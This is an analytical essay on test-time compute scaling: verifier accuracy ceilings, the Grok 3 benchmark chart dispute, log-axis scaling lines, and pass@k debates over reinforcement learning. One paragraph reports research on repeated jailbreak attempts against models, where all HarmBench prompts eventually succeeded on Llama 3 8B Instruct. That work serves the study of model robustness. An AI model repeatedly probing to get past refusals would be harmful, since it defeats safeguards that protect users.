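If a verifier accepts some wrong answers, selected accuracy has a limit that more compute cannot raise. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied systems that generate programs until one passes a set of tests. If 80% of a model's passing programs are correct, a passing program has an 80% chance of being correct however many attempts it took to find. More attempts therefore cannot bring the model up to the accuracy of a stronger one that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt.

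They tested this on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, each of which has a small original set of tests and a much larger extended set. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to judge whether programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the extended tests more often than those from stronger models. Several of the weaker models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited compute. Without the extended tests, the researchers would have missed the problem, because the same tests would have both chosen and graded the answers. Tasks with especially poor tests caused most of the effect, so better tests would shrink it.

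Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave one point for a correct program and took away up to eight for a wrong one that passed the tests. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they show, even with compute treated as free. The models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. The penalty for these wrong programs makes the curve turn down, whereas a curve that counted only correct programs would level off.

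Iyengar's paper, from October 2026, turns this limit into an exact formula. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The system picks at random among the accepted answers and fails if there are none. With N attempts at one question:

selected accuracy = (τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = τp + f(1 − p)

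Here s is the chance that the verifier accepts any given attempt. The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N attempts, which approaches 1 as N grows. The score therefore rises toward the first factor but can't exceed it.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. On a question that the model gets right 30% of the time, the ceiling on the chosen answer's accuracy is 79%. With 10 attempts, accuracy already reaches 78%, while coverage is 97%. On a question that the model gets right only 2% of the time, most of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong. The ceiling there is about 16%, although coverage passes 85% with 100 attempts and keeps climbing. Extra attempts add most to coverage on hard questions, where the same verifier does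 worst.

The formula also resolves an apparent contradiction between two findings. Stroebl and colleagues found that the accepted programs of weaker models are more often wrong. Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models are more often accepted: on HumanEval, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Both can be true because the first finding is about the share of accepted programs that are wrong, and the second is about the share of wrong programs that are accepted. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, while another is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. If the tests accept every correct program, about 3% of the stronger model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 12% of the weaker model's, because the weaker model writes far more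 wrong programs.

Real judges also share mistakes, which makes the problem worse. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Of 11,015 wrong answers, a third were judged correct by at least six of the eight models. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one changed the accuracy of the selected answers by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, where the judges' errors overlapped less, using nine verdicts raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidate answers.

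The choice of verifier can matter even more. On MATH-500, a method that combines scores from many verifiers reached between 86% and 93%, depending on the number of candidates, while selection by the judges reached about 81%. On GPQA, the same method reached about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict. A caption that says only "best of 64" omits the choice of verifier, which can change the score by 10 points.

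A ceiling can also make the early part of a curve a poor guide to the rest. Iyengar fitted a power law, a standard type of smooth growth curve, to the first 32 attempts per problem and used it to predict results for up to 8,192. With a simulated verifier, the power law's predictions were off by an average of 7.6 points because it kept rising after the real curve had levelled off, while the formula's were off by 1.9. With real tests on CodeContests, the formula's advantage was much smaller, with an average error of 2.1 points compared with 2.8 for the power law.

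Verifiers can still be worth using. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes earlier work proving that methods with a verifier can outperform methods without one as compute grows. CodeMonkeys gained nearly 12 points over random choice by using tests that its own model had written. But a plot of selected accuracy measures the model and the verifier together, so either may be the cause of a plateau.

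### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, xAI launched two reasoning models, Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini, with charts comparing them to rivals. Its launch page, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), reports that Grok 3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME with "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". This means that Grok 3 attempted each problem 64 times and its final answer was chosen by majority vote.

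An OpenAI employee objected on X that the chart set this score against a single-attempt score for o3-mini-high, OpenAI's small reasoning model at its high effort setting. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures for both sides:

| Model | Single attempt | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | Not shown |

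With one attempt each, OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored higher than both Grok models. The Grok models came out ahead when their voting scores were compared with o3-mini-high's single-attempt score. The chart didn't show which model would lead if all three were scored by voting, because it had no voting score for o3-mini-high.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had followed OpenAI's practice. The style of the chart did match OpenAI's o1 announcement, which used solid bars for single attempts and a shaded region on top for a vote among 64 attempts. xAI had also disclosed its single-attempt scores and labelled the 93.3% as a vote, so a careful reader could work out what had happened.

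The precedent does less to justify the comparison. In the o1 announcement, OpenAI gave voting scores for both GPT-4o and o1, so readers could compare like with like. Data Phoenix points to a later OpenAI chart in which o3-mini-high beat an older model, o1 at medium effort, even though only o1's score used voting. That mismatch put the model OpenAI was promoting at a disadvantage, whereas the one on xAI's chart favoured the new model and determined which model came first on the 2025 AIME.

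The single-attempt results don't show that the Grok models were generally worse, either. Grok 3 mini's 4.6-point deficit on the 2025 AIME is about one and a half questions out of the 30 on that year's two exams. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode outscored o3-mini-high on the 2024 AIME, GPQA and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and that extra compute raised its scores further.

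Knowing that two scores are of the same type doesn't tell the reader how much compute each one used. Even two single-attempt scores can come from chains of thought of very different lengths. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, published the day after the launch, asked what the shaded regions represented and noted that nobody outside the companies knew the inference cost behind each bar. The text of xAI's page labels the 93.3% as cons@64, but the next sentence gives 84.6% on GPQA and 79.4% on LiveCodeBench without saying whether those were votes too.

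## What a straight line on a logarithmic axis proves

In the test-time panel of OpenAI's o1 chart, accuracy climbs by about the same amount each time compute grows tenfold. A system that tries each question repeatedly, and gets credit if any attempt is right, can produce the same straight line. So the line by itself doesn't show that a model reasons better the longer it works, or that it is doing anything better than trying repeatedly.

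### How repeated attempts produce a straight line

On a single question that a model gets right with chance p per attempt, coverage after k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Each extra attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt has failed by 1 − p, so coverage approaches 100% exponentially. If p is 10%, coverage is 65% after 10 attempts and 99.997% after 100. On a logarithmic axis this curve is a fairly steep S. For any p, coverage rises from 10% to 90% as the number of attempts grows about 22-fold, and this rise starts after fewer attempts on easier questions.

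A benchmark score averages many of these curves. If the questions differ greatly in difficulty, the curves rise one after another along the axis, and their average can look straight.

Suppose the success chances are spread evenly in logarithm from 1 in 10,000 to 1. A quarter of the questions then have a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, another quarter between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and so on. The average coverage is:

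coverage(k) = (1 / ln 10,000) × ∫ [1 − (1 − p)^k] / p dp, with p running from 1/10,000 to 1

This gives about 11% with one attempt, 32% with 10, 56% with 100 and 80% with 1,000. The gains are 21, 24 and 24 points, and most people would draw a straight line through the four points on a chart, even though the thousandth attempt is no better than the first and no attempt uses information from another.

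The line is nearly straight because k attempts are usually enough to solve a question if the chance of success on each attempt is well above 1/k, and usually not enough if it is well below. Ten times as many attempts lower that threshold tenfold, which takes in another quarter of the questions and raises coverage by roughly 25 points. Coverage keeps rising at this rate only while enough questions remain below the threshold. The tenfold increase to 10,000 attempts adds 17 points, bringing coverage to 98%, and the next can add only the last two.

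A different mix of questions changes the shape of the curve, even if the single-attempt score stays the same. The table compares this benchmark with two others. On the second benchmark, the model has an 11% chance of answering each question correctly. On the third, it always gets 11% of the questions right and has a 1 in 10,000 chance on each of the rest.

| Attempts per question | Chances spread evenly in logarithm | Same 11% chance on every question | Certain on 11%, 1 in 10,000 on the rest |
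|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 10 | 32% | 69% | 11% |
| 100 | 56% | Over 99.9% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 80% | Over 99.9% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 98% | Over 99.9% | 67% |

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) measures this spread of difficulty as the variance of the success chances divided by s(1 − s), where s is their average. This ratio is 0 when all questions are equally hard and 1 when the model either always or never solves each one. The three benchmarks in the table score about 0.44, 0 and 1. Only the one at 0.44 has a line that looks straight from the start, although a mid-range value doesn't guarantee this.

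The same reasoning applies to longer chains of thought. Suppose each question takes roughly a certain amount of compute to solve. The score at a given budget is then the share of questions that need no more than that budget. The score forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis if the logarithms of those compute requirements are evenly spread, whether the model solves the questions by retrying or by careful deduction. The slope is the share of questions that the model can newly solve when the budget grows tenfold. On a 15-question AIME paper, a slope of 30 points means four or five more questions.

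Repeated sampling can reproduce o1's slope. If the chances of solving each question in one attempt are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 in 1,000 to 1, coverage rises from 22% with two attempts to 82% with 200. Ord read the o1 chart as rising from about 20% to 80%, also over a hundredfold range. The slope therefore can't rule out that o1 works by retrying, but the match doesn't show that it does, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how hard the questions were for the underlying model.

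### The share of very hard questions

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem about the top end of a coverage curve. They started from a pattern that Brown and colleagues had found in their repeated-sampling data:

−log(coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and benchmark. When coverage is close to 100%, the left side nearly equals the share of questions still unsolved, so that share falls as a power law, shrinking by the same factor with every tenfold increase in attempts. This is puzzling because the chance of failure on any single question falls exponentially with more attempts, which is much faster.

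The explanation lies in the hardest questions. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Suppose that near p = 0 the density of questions, meaning how thickly they are packed around each success chance, is C × p^(b − 1) for some constant C. Averaging the failures over the questions gives:

unsolved share ≈ ∫ C p^(b − 1) e^(−kp) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

The gamma function Γ(b) is constant for a given b. Many exponential curves with different rates thus add up to a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: if the unsolved share follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero must have this form.

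For small x, the share of questions with a success chance below x is proportional to x^b. A small b means that many questions are close to impossible for the model. If b is 1, making 10 times as many attempts cuts the unsolved share to a tenth. The same cut takes 100 times as many attempts if b is 0.5, and 10,000 times as many if b is 0.25.

A benchmark can follow a power law without producing a straight line, and vice versa. In the worked case, every question has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of being solved on each attempt, so the unsolved share falls exponentially rather than as a power law once the number of attempts goes well past 10,000. Schaeffer and colleagues derive the same result for this distribution. If success chances are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1 on an ordinary scale, the unsolved share after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), which approaches a power law with b =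 1 as k grows. But coverage is then 50%, 91% and 99% at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, which is far from a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on two existing datasets. The first, from Brown and colleagues, covered the Pythia family of language models on 128 MATH problems. The second covered repeated attempts to jailbreak AI models, which means getting them to answer requests they should refuse, with 159 prompts from HarmBench. In both, failures on each problem or prompt fell exponentially. The average over all problems or prompts fell as a power law for most models, and those models had the predicted pile-up of very small success chances.

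The exception is good evidence for the theory. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average failure rate of the jailbreaks fell faster than any power law. All 159 prompts had worked on that model within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no prompts with almost no chance of working to slow the fall in the average.

This gives a better way to predict a curve than extending the line. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the success chances and calculated the exponent from that. On artificial data with a known exponent, their error was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the coverage curve. Researchers using this method still have to guess the success chances on the hardest questions. From 1,000 attempts at a single question, they can't distinguish a chance of 1 in 5,000 from 1 in 5 million, because both will usually produce no successes.

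Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures for why success chances are spread in a way that produces regular curves. One is that benchmark designers deliberately choose questions with a range of difficulty. The other is that researchers may be more inclined to report a clean pattern than a messy one. Either would make regular curves more common in published work than they would be on an arbitrary collection of tasks.

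The slope of a scaling plot therefore depends on both the model and the benchmark. Changing the questions can double or halve it. If the model from the worked case is tested on a benchmark where its chances of success range from 1 in 100 million to certainty, the slope halves to about 12 points per tenfold increase. But a large improvement in the model can leave the slope unchanged. If the model becomes ten times more likely to solve each hard question on the original benchmark, the curve moves left because the model needs a tenth as many attempts, but the middle of the curve gets no steeper.

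### Toby Ord's case against the line

In two essays published by Forethought in January 2025, Ord made the best-known argument against taking these lines at face value. *The Scaling Paradox* came first, and his essay on what he calls "log-x charts" followed eight days later.

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, such as the usual chart of the number of transistors on a chip, exponential growth looks like a steady straight line. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, as it is for compute in a test-time scaling plot, a straight line looks like steady progress but represents sharply diminishing returns.

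If a score rises 30 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, each extra point requires about 8% more compute than the point before. Going from 79% to 80% therefore takes about 93 times as much extra compute as going from 20% to 21%, though the two steps look identical on the chart.

Ord adds that computer scientists often take exponential growth in compute as a sign that a problem, or at least the current approach to it, is intractable. This part of the argument is weaker, because in computer science the compute usually grows with the size of the problem, which has no upper limit, whereas a benchmark score can't exceed 100%. In the worked case, going from the first attempt to a nearly perfect score increases the compute by a factor of roughly 10,000. That may be far too expensive, but that depends on the size of the factor and the price of an attempt, and neither can be read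 from the shape of the line.

Ord's second complaint is that exponentially rising compute is typical of brute force. He points out that the repeated-sampling curves in *Large Language Monkeys* are also close to straight between about 20% and 80%, so o1 can't be distinguished from repeated sampling by the shape of its curve. He guesses that o1 does better than brute force, since otherwise it would be hard to explain why it took so long to develop, but he doesn't think the published data support this much.

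The day after o1 launched, ARC Prize, the organisation behind a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, had already noted the likeness in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize compared o1's line with results from Ryan Greenblatt, who had GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle and checked them against the puzzle's worked examples. Greenblatt's accuracy also rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of programs. ARC Prize adds that a search with no AI could solve at least half of the puzzles, though beating the benchmark that way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle.

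Even with a perfect external verifier to confirm answers, accuracy rises logarithmically only over the range where the remaining questions are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of the compute needed to solve them. ARC Prize therefore overstates the case when it predicts that accuracy will keep rising logarithmically as long as the search has such a verifier.

The derivation supports Ord's point about shape, but the chart's vertical axis shows pass@1, whereas the curves in *Large Language Monkeys* show coverage. This means o1 got no credit for right answers it had considered and rejected. Repeated tries alone would not have raised pass@1, so if o1's long chains do amount to one try after another, the model must also be good at recognising when a try has succeeded.

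### The enthusiastic reading

Some AI alignment researchers drew a much more optimistic conclusion from the o1 chart. They saw it as the start of a second kind of scaling, in which more compute used while answering appeared to improve a model's decisions, much as earlier scaling laws had shown that more training compute improved its predictions. The strongest version of this view was that o1 had removed one of the last hard barriers to artificial general intelligence.

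Part of the case was that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes and change approach, whereas the gains from majority voting soon level off. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown stressed that the model began doing these things unprompted while the team was looking for ways to make it do them.

Noam Brown pointed out that a typical query to a language model cost about a cent, while people would pay millions of dollars for answers to some problems. That leaves room to increase test-time compute by a factor of about 100 million, or eight tenfold steps, while the o1 chart covers only two.

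The derivation doesn't undermine the claim about learned skills, because that claim doesn't depend on the line. The evidence for it is what o1 writes in its chains of thought and the improvement in its single answers. The comparison with voting also holds, at least for o1, which gained far more per tenfold increase in compute from longer reasoning than from voting, although voting started from a higher score.

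The extrapolation fails because a line that has reached 80% on AIME and rises 30 points per tenfold step would hit 100% before the next step was complete. Gains from later steps would have to come on harder problems, and the AIME line doesn't show how many of those each step would make solvable. Every step might add many, or there might be a large gap, as in the third column of the table, where a thousandfold increase in attempts adds only 8 points and the next tenfold increase adds 48.

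A gap like that can lead a reader to expect too little or too much from extra compute. Someone who stopped at 100 attempts on that third benchmark would conclude that more compute was useless, just before most of the gains appeared. On the first benchmark, the score rose 24 points between 100 and 1,000 attempts, so a reader would expect another 24 from the next tenfold increase, when only 20 points remained.

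### Whether a percentage point is the right unit

Logarithmic axes are normal in research on scaling because the quantities researchers study range over many factors of ten, and on an ordinary axis most of the points would crowd against the left-hand edge. The o1 chart's use of one therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI meant to deceive people. Ord's complaint about cost still stands, though, because a reader who overlooks the logarithmic axis will misjudge the cost just as badly even if the axis is conventional.

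The meaning of a straight line depends on which axes are logarithmic. The standard charts for training compute use logarithmic scales on both axes, so a straight line there is a power law. The o1 chart uses one only on the horizontal axis. Ord finds the returns poor in both cases. In one well-known training chart, compute had to grow a millionfold to halve the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

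In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, David Manheim asks what better scaling of that loss could even look like. Loss can't go below zero, and in practice it can't get close, because some text is random. Predicting other text takes a lot of computation. For example, someone who wrote a list of large numbers followed by their prime factors could have chosen the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right has to factor each number, which gets rapidly harder as the numbers grow. Manheim concludes that the steep rise in compute may be a feature of the tasks, and adds that there is "no natural scale for intelligence".

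His reply concerns training, but the point about limits applies even more directly to benchmark scores. Every score curve must flatten as it nears 100%, so the flattening is not evidence that a method has reached its own limit. Ord accepts this and describes the full curves as S-shaped, but he still thinks "logarithmic returns" is a fair summary because most of the gains come in the straight part.

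A deeper objection is that equal steps in score needn't be equal steps in ability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes this case about charts of scores over time. The designers of a typical benchmark choose its tasks and their weights, and those choices stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. If a new model's score jumps by 20 points on FrontierMath, which has 300 problems, the model may be much better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one skill that lets it solve 60 similar problems. The essay recommends using such scores mainly to rank models and warns against reading anything into the shape of a curve.

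In the worked case, the apparent returns to compute depend heavily on the unit. A question's hardness can be measured by the average number of attempts the model needs to solve it, which is 1/p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For large k, the model has about a 63% chance of solving a question of hardness k in k attempts, so with ten times the compute it has the same chance on questions ten times as hard. The same results therefore show returns proportional to compute when measured in hardness, but logarithmic returns, which look poor, when measured in percentage points.

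Which unit is better depends on the purpose. For a company that needs a system to handle 95% of its customers' questions, percentage points on a benchmark of similar questions are close to what matters, and Ord's warning about cost applies in full. If a mathematician wants a proof of one particular theorem, the share of other problems solved hardly matters.

A straight line on a logarithmic axis is even less direct evidence of financial value. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ben West asked Ord about an OpenAI post reporting that the company's compute and revenue had each roughly tripled every year. West thought OpenAI was arguing that exponentially rising costs are affordable if the value of the results also rises exponentially. Ord accepted the figures but doubted that compute was driving revenue in such exact proportion. He thought it more likely that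 revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford.

Ord had already acknowledged in *The Scaling Paradox* that real-world benefits might grow much faster than benchmark scores, so he and his critics agree more than it seems. A straight line on a log-x chart shows that each additional point takes more compute than the last, but not whether the gain is worth that compute, because neither axis measures practical value.

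### Adding a brute-force baseline

The most useful part of Ord's argument is his call for developers to show a brute-force curve alongside a new model's. If both methods are tested on the same questions, the mix of difficulty is the same, so a difference between them can't come from the choice of benchmark. This removes much of the ambiguity.

The baseline needs a precise definition because "brute force" can refer to very different scores. *When More Sampling Hurts* includes results for a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, that made 256 attempts at each MATH-500 problem. Coverage reached 88%, but a majority vote levelled off at 45%. A reasoning model that scored 60% with the same compute would beat the majority vote by 15 percentage points but fall 28 points short of coverage.

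It is best to plot both the vote and coverage for short chains. Suppose a developer runs a reasoning model with longer and longer chains, and also with many short ones, using the same total compute at each point. If the long chains score below the vote, the extra reasoning is a worse use of compute than asking again. If they score between the vote and coverage, longer reasoning gives the user more correct answers than voting, but the gain might come from choosing better among answers that short chains could also have found. Only a score above coverage shows that the long chains solve questions that the same amount of retrying would have missed.

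The choice of model for the baseline also matters. Retrying with the same model isolates the effect of longer chains, but if the baseline uses an older model, such as GPT-4o in o1's case, the gap between the curves also includes whatever the new model gained from training. That gap could exist even if longer reasoning added nothing. OpenAI's chart doesn't include a retry baseline with either model.

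## Using pass@k curves to judge what a model can do

Researchers also use coverage curves to judge which problems a model can solve at all. They count a problem as within the model's reach if even one of 1,000 attempts succeeds, and out of reach otherwise. In 2025 this reasoning led to a much-debated claim about what reinforcement learning adds to a language model, and to an estimate of how much of a very hard benchmark models could then solve.

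### Curves that cross

The debate is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared models trained this way with their base models, the same models before RLVR. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds.

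The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, on six benchmarks ranging from primary-school problems to AIME 2024. The largest k was usually 128, but 1,024 on AIME. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Two other trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, led their base models by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 at small k but fell behind as k grew. The pattern was the same on programming problems and on mathematics problems with images, though the starting models there had already been trained to follow instructions.

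Longer training made the contrast stronger. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 test problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level benchmark.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it to solve new problems. They also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On 51 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the base model didn't solve.

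By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation (on solutions written by a stronger model) stayed above its base model along the whole curve. This suggests that it had learned something the base model lacked.

Yue and colleagues describe the crossing as consistent across all benchmarks, but their detailed results include exceptions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RLVR algorithms, and on MATH500 all six versions were still ahead of the base model at k = 256, though by only one to six problems out of 500. After longer training with one of the algorithms, that version fell four problems behind the base model.

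### Guessing at large k

Given enough attempts, a model will guess some answers correctly. If a question has 30 possible answers, the chance that at least one of 100 random guesses is right is 1 − (29/30)^100, or about 97%.

| Blind guesses | Coverage with 30 possible answers | Coverage with 1,000 possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 29% | 1% |
| 100 | 97% | 10% |
| 1,024 | Over 99.99% | 64% |

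The last column applies to AIME, whose answers run from 0 to 999. One blind guess is unlikely to be right, but 1,024 blind guesses at each of 30 problems would solve about 19 of them. A real model's wrong answers come from mistaken calculations and aren't spread evenly over the range, so we can't use this figure to estimate how many of the base model's 23 successes were lucky. Still, at k = 1,024, a correct final answer is weak evidence that the model can solve the problem.

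Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that correct answers could be lucky guesses. They point out that a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and that many MATH500 answers contain roots or fractions, which are hard to guess. They also read chains of thought from problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems.

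For AIME 2024, they removed problems that a base model could sometimes answer correctly without writing out its reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. The base model solved seven of these less than 5% of the time. They set one of the seven aside as ambiguous and found a sound solution for five of the other six.

These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole pattern, especially in programming. The AIME evidence is weaker because it rests on six problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 points on a 30-problem curve, so a few lucky answers could greatly shift the point where the curves cross.

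Whether a model appears able to solve a problem can depend on how many attempts it gets. AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported that their trained model solved four AIME problems that its starting model failed in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues kept sampling the starting model and report, on the project page for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, that it solved three of the problems within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120.

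Blind guessing would have had about a 99% chance of hitting the fourth answer in that many tries. The useful evidence is therefore the correct reasoning that Yue and colleagues published for each problem. The starting model had learned from the solutions of a stronger reasoning model, so the case is also weak evidence of what pre-training alone provides.

### Requiring a minimum success rate

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose counting a problem only if the model solves it often enough. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the attempts are correct. At τ = 0.2, the model has to be right at least one time in five. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this measure over all thresholds:

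pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) × Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

Every threshold has the same weight at k = 1, but at k = 256 about 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%. The right-hand end of a coverage curve therefore depends almost entirely on whether the model ever solves each problem, rather than on how reliably it does so.

Dragoi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and several versions they trained with RLVR. On a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers, the starting model reached 100% coverage with 8,192 attempts. On a harder version of the test, it was well ahead of the trained models at large k, but its Cover@τ had dropped sharply by the time the threshold τ reached 2.5%. If the harder questions have a similar number of possible answers, random guessing would succeed more than 2.5% of the time, which makes much of that lead poor evidence of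 reasoning.

The trained models did better than the starting model at higher thresholds. Averaged over five types of mathematics task, the starting model solved 14.9% of problems at least one time in five and 1.1% at least four times in five. A version trained with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, solved 22.7% and 12.0% at the same thresholds.

These results show what a user gains from training, but they don't refute Yue and colleagues, who also say that training turns rare successes into frequent ones. A threshold high enough to exclude guesses also excludes real solutions that the model finds once in 500 attempts, which are the solutions in dispute.

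### Requiring sound reasoning

Another remedy is to check the reasoning directly. In 2025 Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt only if the final answer is correct and a second language model, used as a judge, classifies the chain of thought as correct. They argued that base models appeared to have an advantage at large k because pass@k doesn't check the reasoning. Their argument depends on the judge detecting incorrect reasoning.

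Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this by inserting errors into copies of 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy of each solution had a wrong number in the middle of the reasoning but kept the right answer. Another kept the reasoning and changed only the final answer. A third replaced the correct answer with the same wrong number everywhere it appeared. Three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues had used, R1-distill, then assessed every version.

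| Version of the solution | Accepted by V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6 | Accepted by R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Wrong number mid-chain, right answer | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Reasoning unchanged, wrong final answer | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer used consistently throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the middle of the chain had no measurable effect on any judge. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 mostly checked whether the chain agreed with the final answer, and they accepted wrong answers more often when the chain repeated them. R1-distill accepted most wrong answers whether or not the chain repeated them.

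Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether later steps relied on the planted numbers, so some of those numbers may have been harmless slips. But harmless slips can't explain why two judges preferred the version with more errors.

The extra check also makes less difference on newer models. With 64 attempts, CoT-Pass@k was on average 19.7 points below pass@k for Qwen2.5 models, which Yue and colleagues used in most of their tests, but only 4.1 points below for newer small models. The check filters out many of the older models' answers, but judges that miss planted errors can't establish that the remaining solutions are sound, so CoT-Pass@k doesn't settle the argument.

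The audit also found that the limit on response length strongly affected coverage. On the 2026 AIME, two small Qwen3.5 models reached 40% coverage with 64 attempts when most of their responses hit the limit. With room for about 64,000 tokens per response, they reached 96.7%, so the 40% reflected the length limit more than the models' ability.

### Later evidence on both sides

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao et al., 2025) trained two Qwen2.5 base models on 92,000 problems from six fields, including mathematics, programming and logic, to produce Guru-7B and Guru-32B. On AIME 2024, the pass@k curves of Guru-7B and its base model crossed at k = 64. Guru-32B stayed ahead of its base model across the range tested.

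Cheng and colleagues suggest that stronger base models may discover new solutions more easily during training. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found that the curves crossed for trained versions of the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The two teams used different training data and sampling settings.

The type of problem also matters. On Zebra Puzzles, which are logic puzzles with many simultaneous constraints, both Guru models reached levels of coverage that their base models didn't. Cheng and colleagues generated these puzzles with software and think the pre-training data contained little like them. RLVR may therefore add more on unfamiliar tasks than on mathematics, which the base models had already learned well.

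GRPO, the usual training method, has a weakness on the hardest problems. It has the model attempt a problem several times, then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all eight attempts in a group about 92% of the time.

Cai, Fang and colleagues tried to get around this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). They sampled each training problem up to 256 times to find those at or just beyond the model's limit. They then gave the model 20 to 43 worked solutions from a teacher model and continued with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the whole process three times.

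Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. It also improved single-attempt scores in most cases. Counting each model separately, the base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved.

The gain shows that a training process can raise pass@k at both small and large k, but this one used a teacher's solutions, so it mixed RLVR with distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to expand coverage. Some of the base scores are also suspiciously low. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 15.2% on MATH500 with one attempt, compared with 49.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A length limit that cut off its long responses could explain this, and part of the gain may then come from learning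 to finish within the limit.

Cai and colleagues' results for ordinary RLVR are also mixed. Compared with the base model, pass@256 rose in seven of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, fell in six and stayed the same in two. The average change was only −0.5 points, but individual changes ranged from a loss of 18.2 points to a gain of 24.4.

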